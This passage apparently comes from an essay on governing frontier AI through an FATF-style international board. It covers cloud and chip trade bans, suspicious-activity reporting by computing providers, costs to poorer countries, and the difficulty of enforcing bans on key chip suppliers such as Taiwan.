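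Companies can also move their computing abroad. Financial Radars' *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* (2026) summarises an article in which the journalist Sebastian Mallaby reports that Chinese firms have got around American chip controls by renting data centres in other countries. This is a good reason to include cloud services in the trade ban, as Trager does. Countries outside the board that host data centres would also gain customers, at least until they lost their own chip supply.

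The reports might not be very useful either. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023, often to protect themselves in case something turned out to be wrong. Computing providers facing similar penalties would probably do the same, and few people could tell which reports mattered.

Actualno reports that Trager accepts some of these limits. His board could not verify behaviour as thoroughly as nuclear inspectors do, or stop a secret government programme, unless governments also tracked chips and allowed on-site inspections. He expects the board and the registry to prepare the way for those stronger measures, and eventually for a treaty-based organisation. Countries may never take that step, but a registry would still help show which services depend on which data centres.

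### Who would bear the cost?

Under the FATF, much of the burden has fallen on poorer countries and on people who did nothing wrong. An AI board could avoid some of this by evaluating only countries with large data centres or frontier developers, much as the FATF now concentrates on countries with large financial sectors. A country with neither has little need for a law on AI that develops its own successors, and should not lose access to cloud computing for lacking one. The 2023 offer to monitor companies on behalf of poorer governments would help countries in between, but it would require teams of AI specialists, and a budget like the one FATF members provide for its small secretariat would not cover them.

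A shortage of chips would also hurt the data centres' customers, and eventually patients if hospitals in the small country ran their software there. The board could exempt such uses, but a chip sold for a hospital can also be used to train a model.

The countries that enforce the rules would also lose money. In the example, chip makers lose $600 million in sales each year, mostly in a few places such as Taiwan and South Korea, while everyone shares the benefit. Banks that drop customers in grey-listed countries do so to protect themselves, but a chip maker that obeys a ban gives up a profitable sale, so its government has to force it to comply.

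The 2023 rule is meant to solve this by revoking the certificate of any member that continues to sell. But if Taiwan broke the ban, the other members would have to stop trading AI products with it, even though it makes most of the advanced chips their companies use. This would hurt them far more than the original sale had hurt anyone, and Taiwan would know it. The rule therefore works only on members the others can do without. To get the most important suppliers to comply, the board would have to offer something in return, such as a shared fund to compensate them for lost sales.
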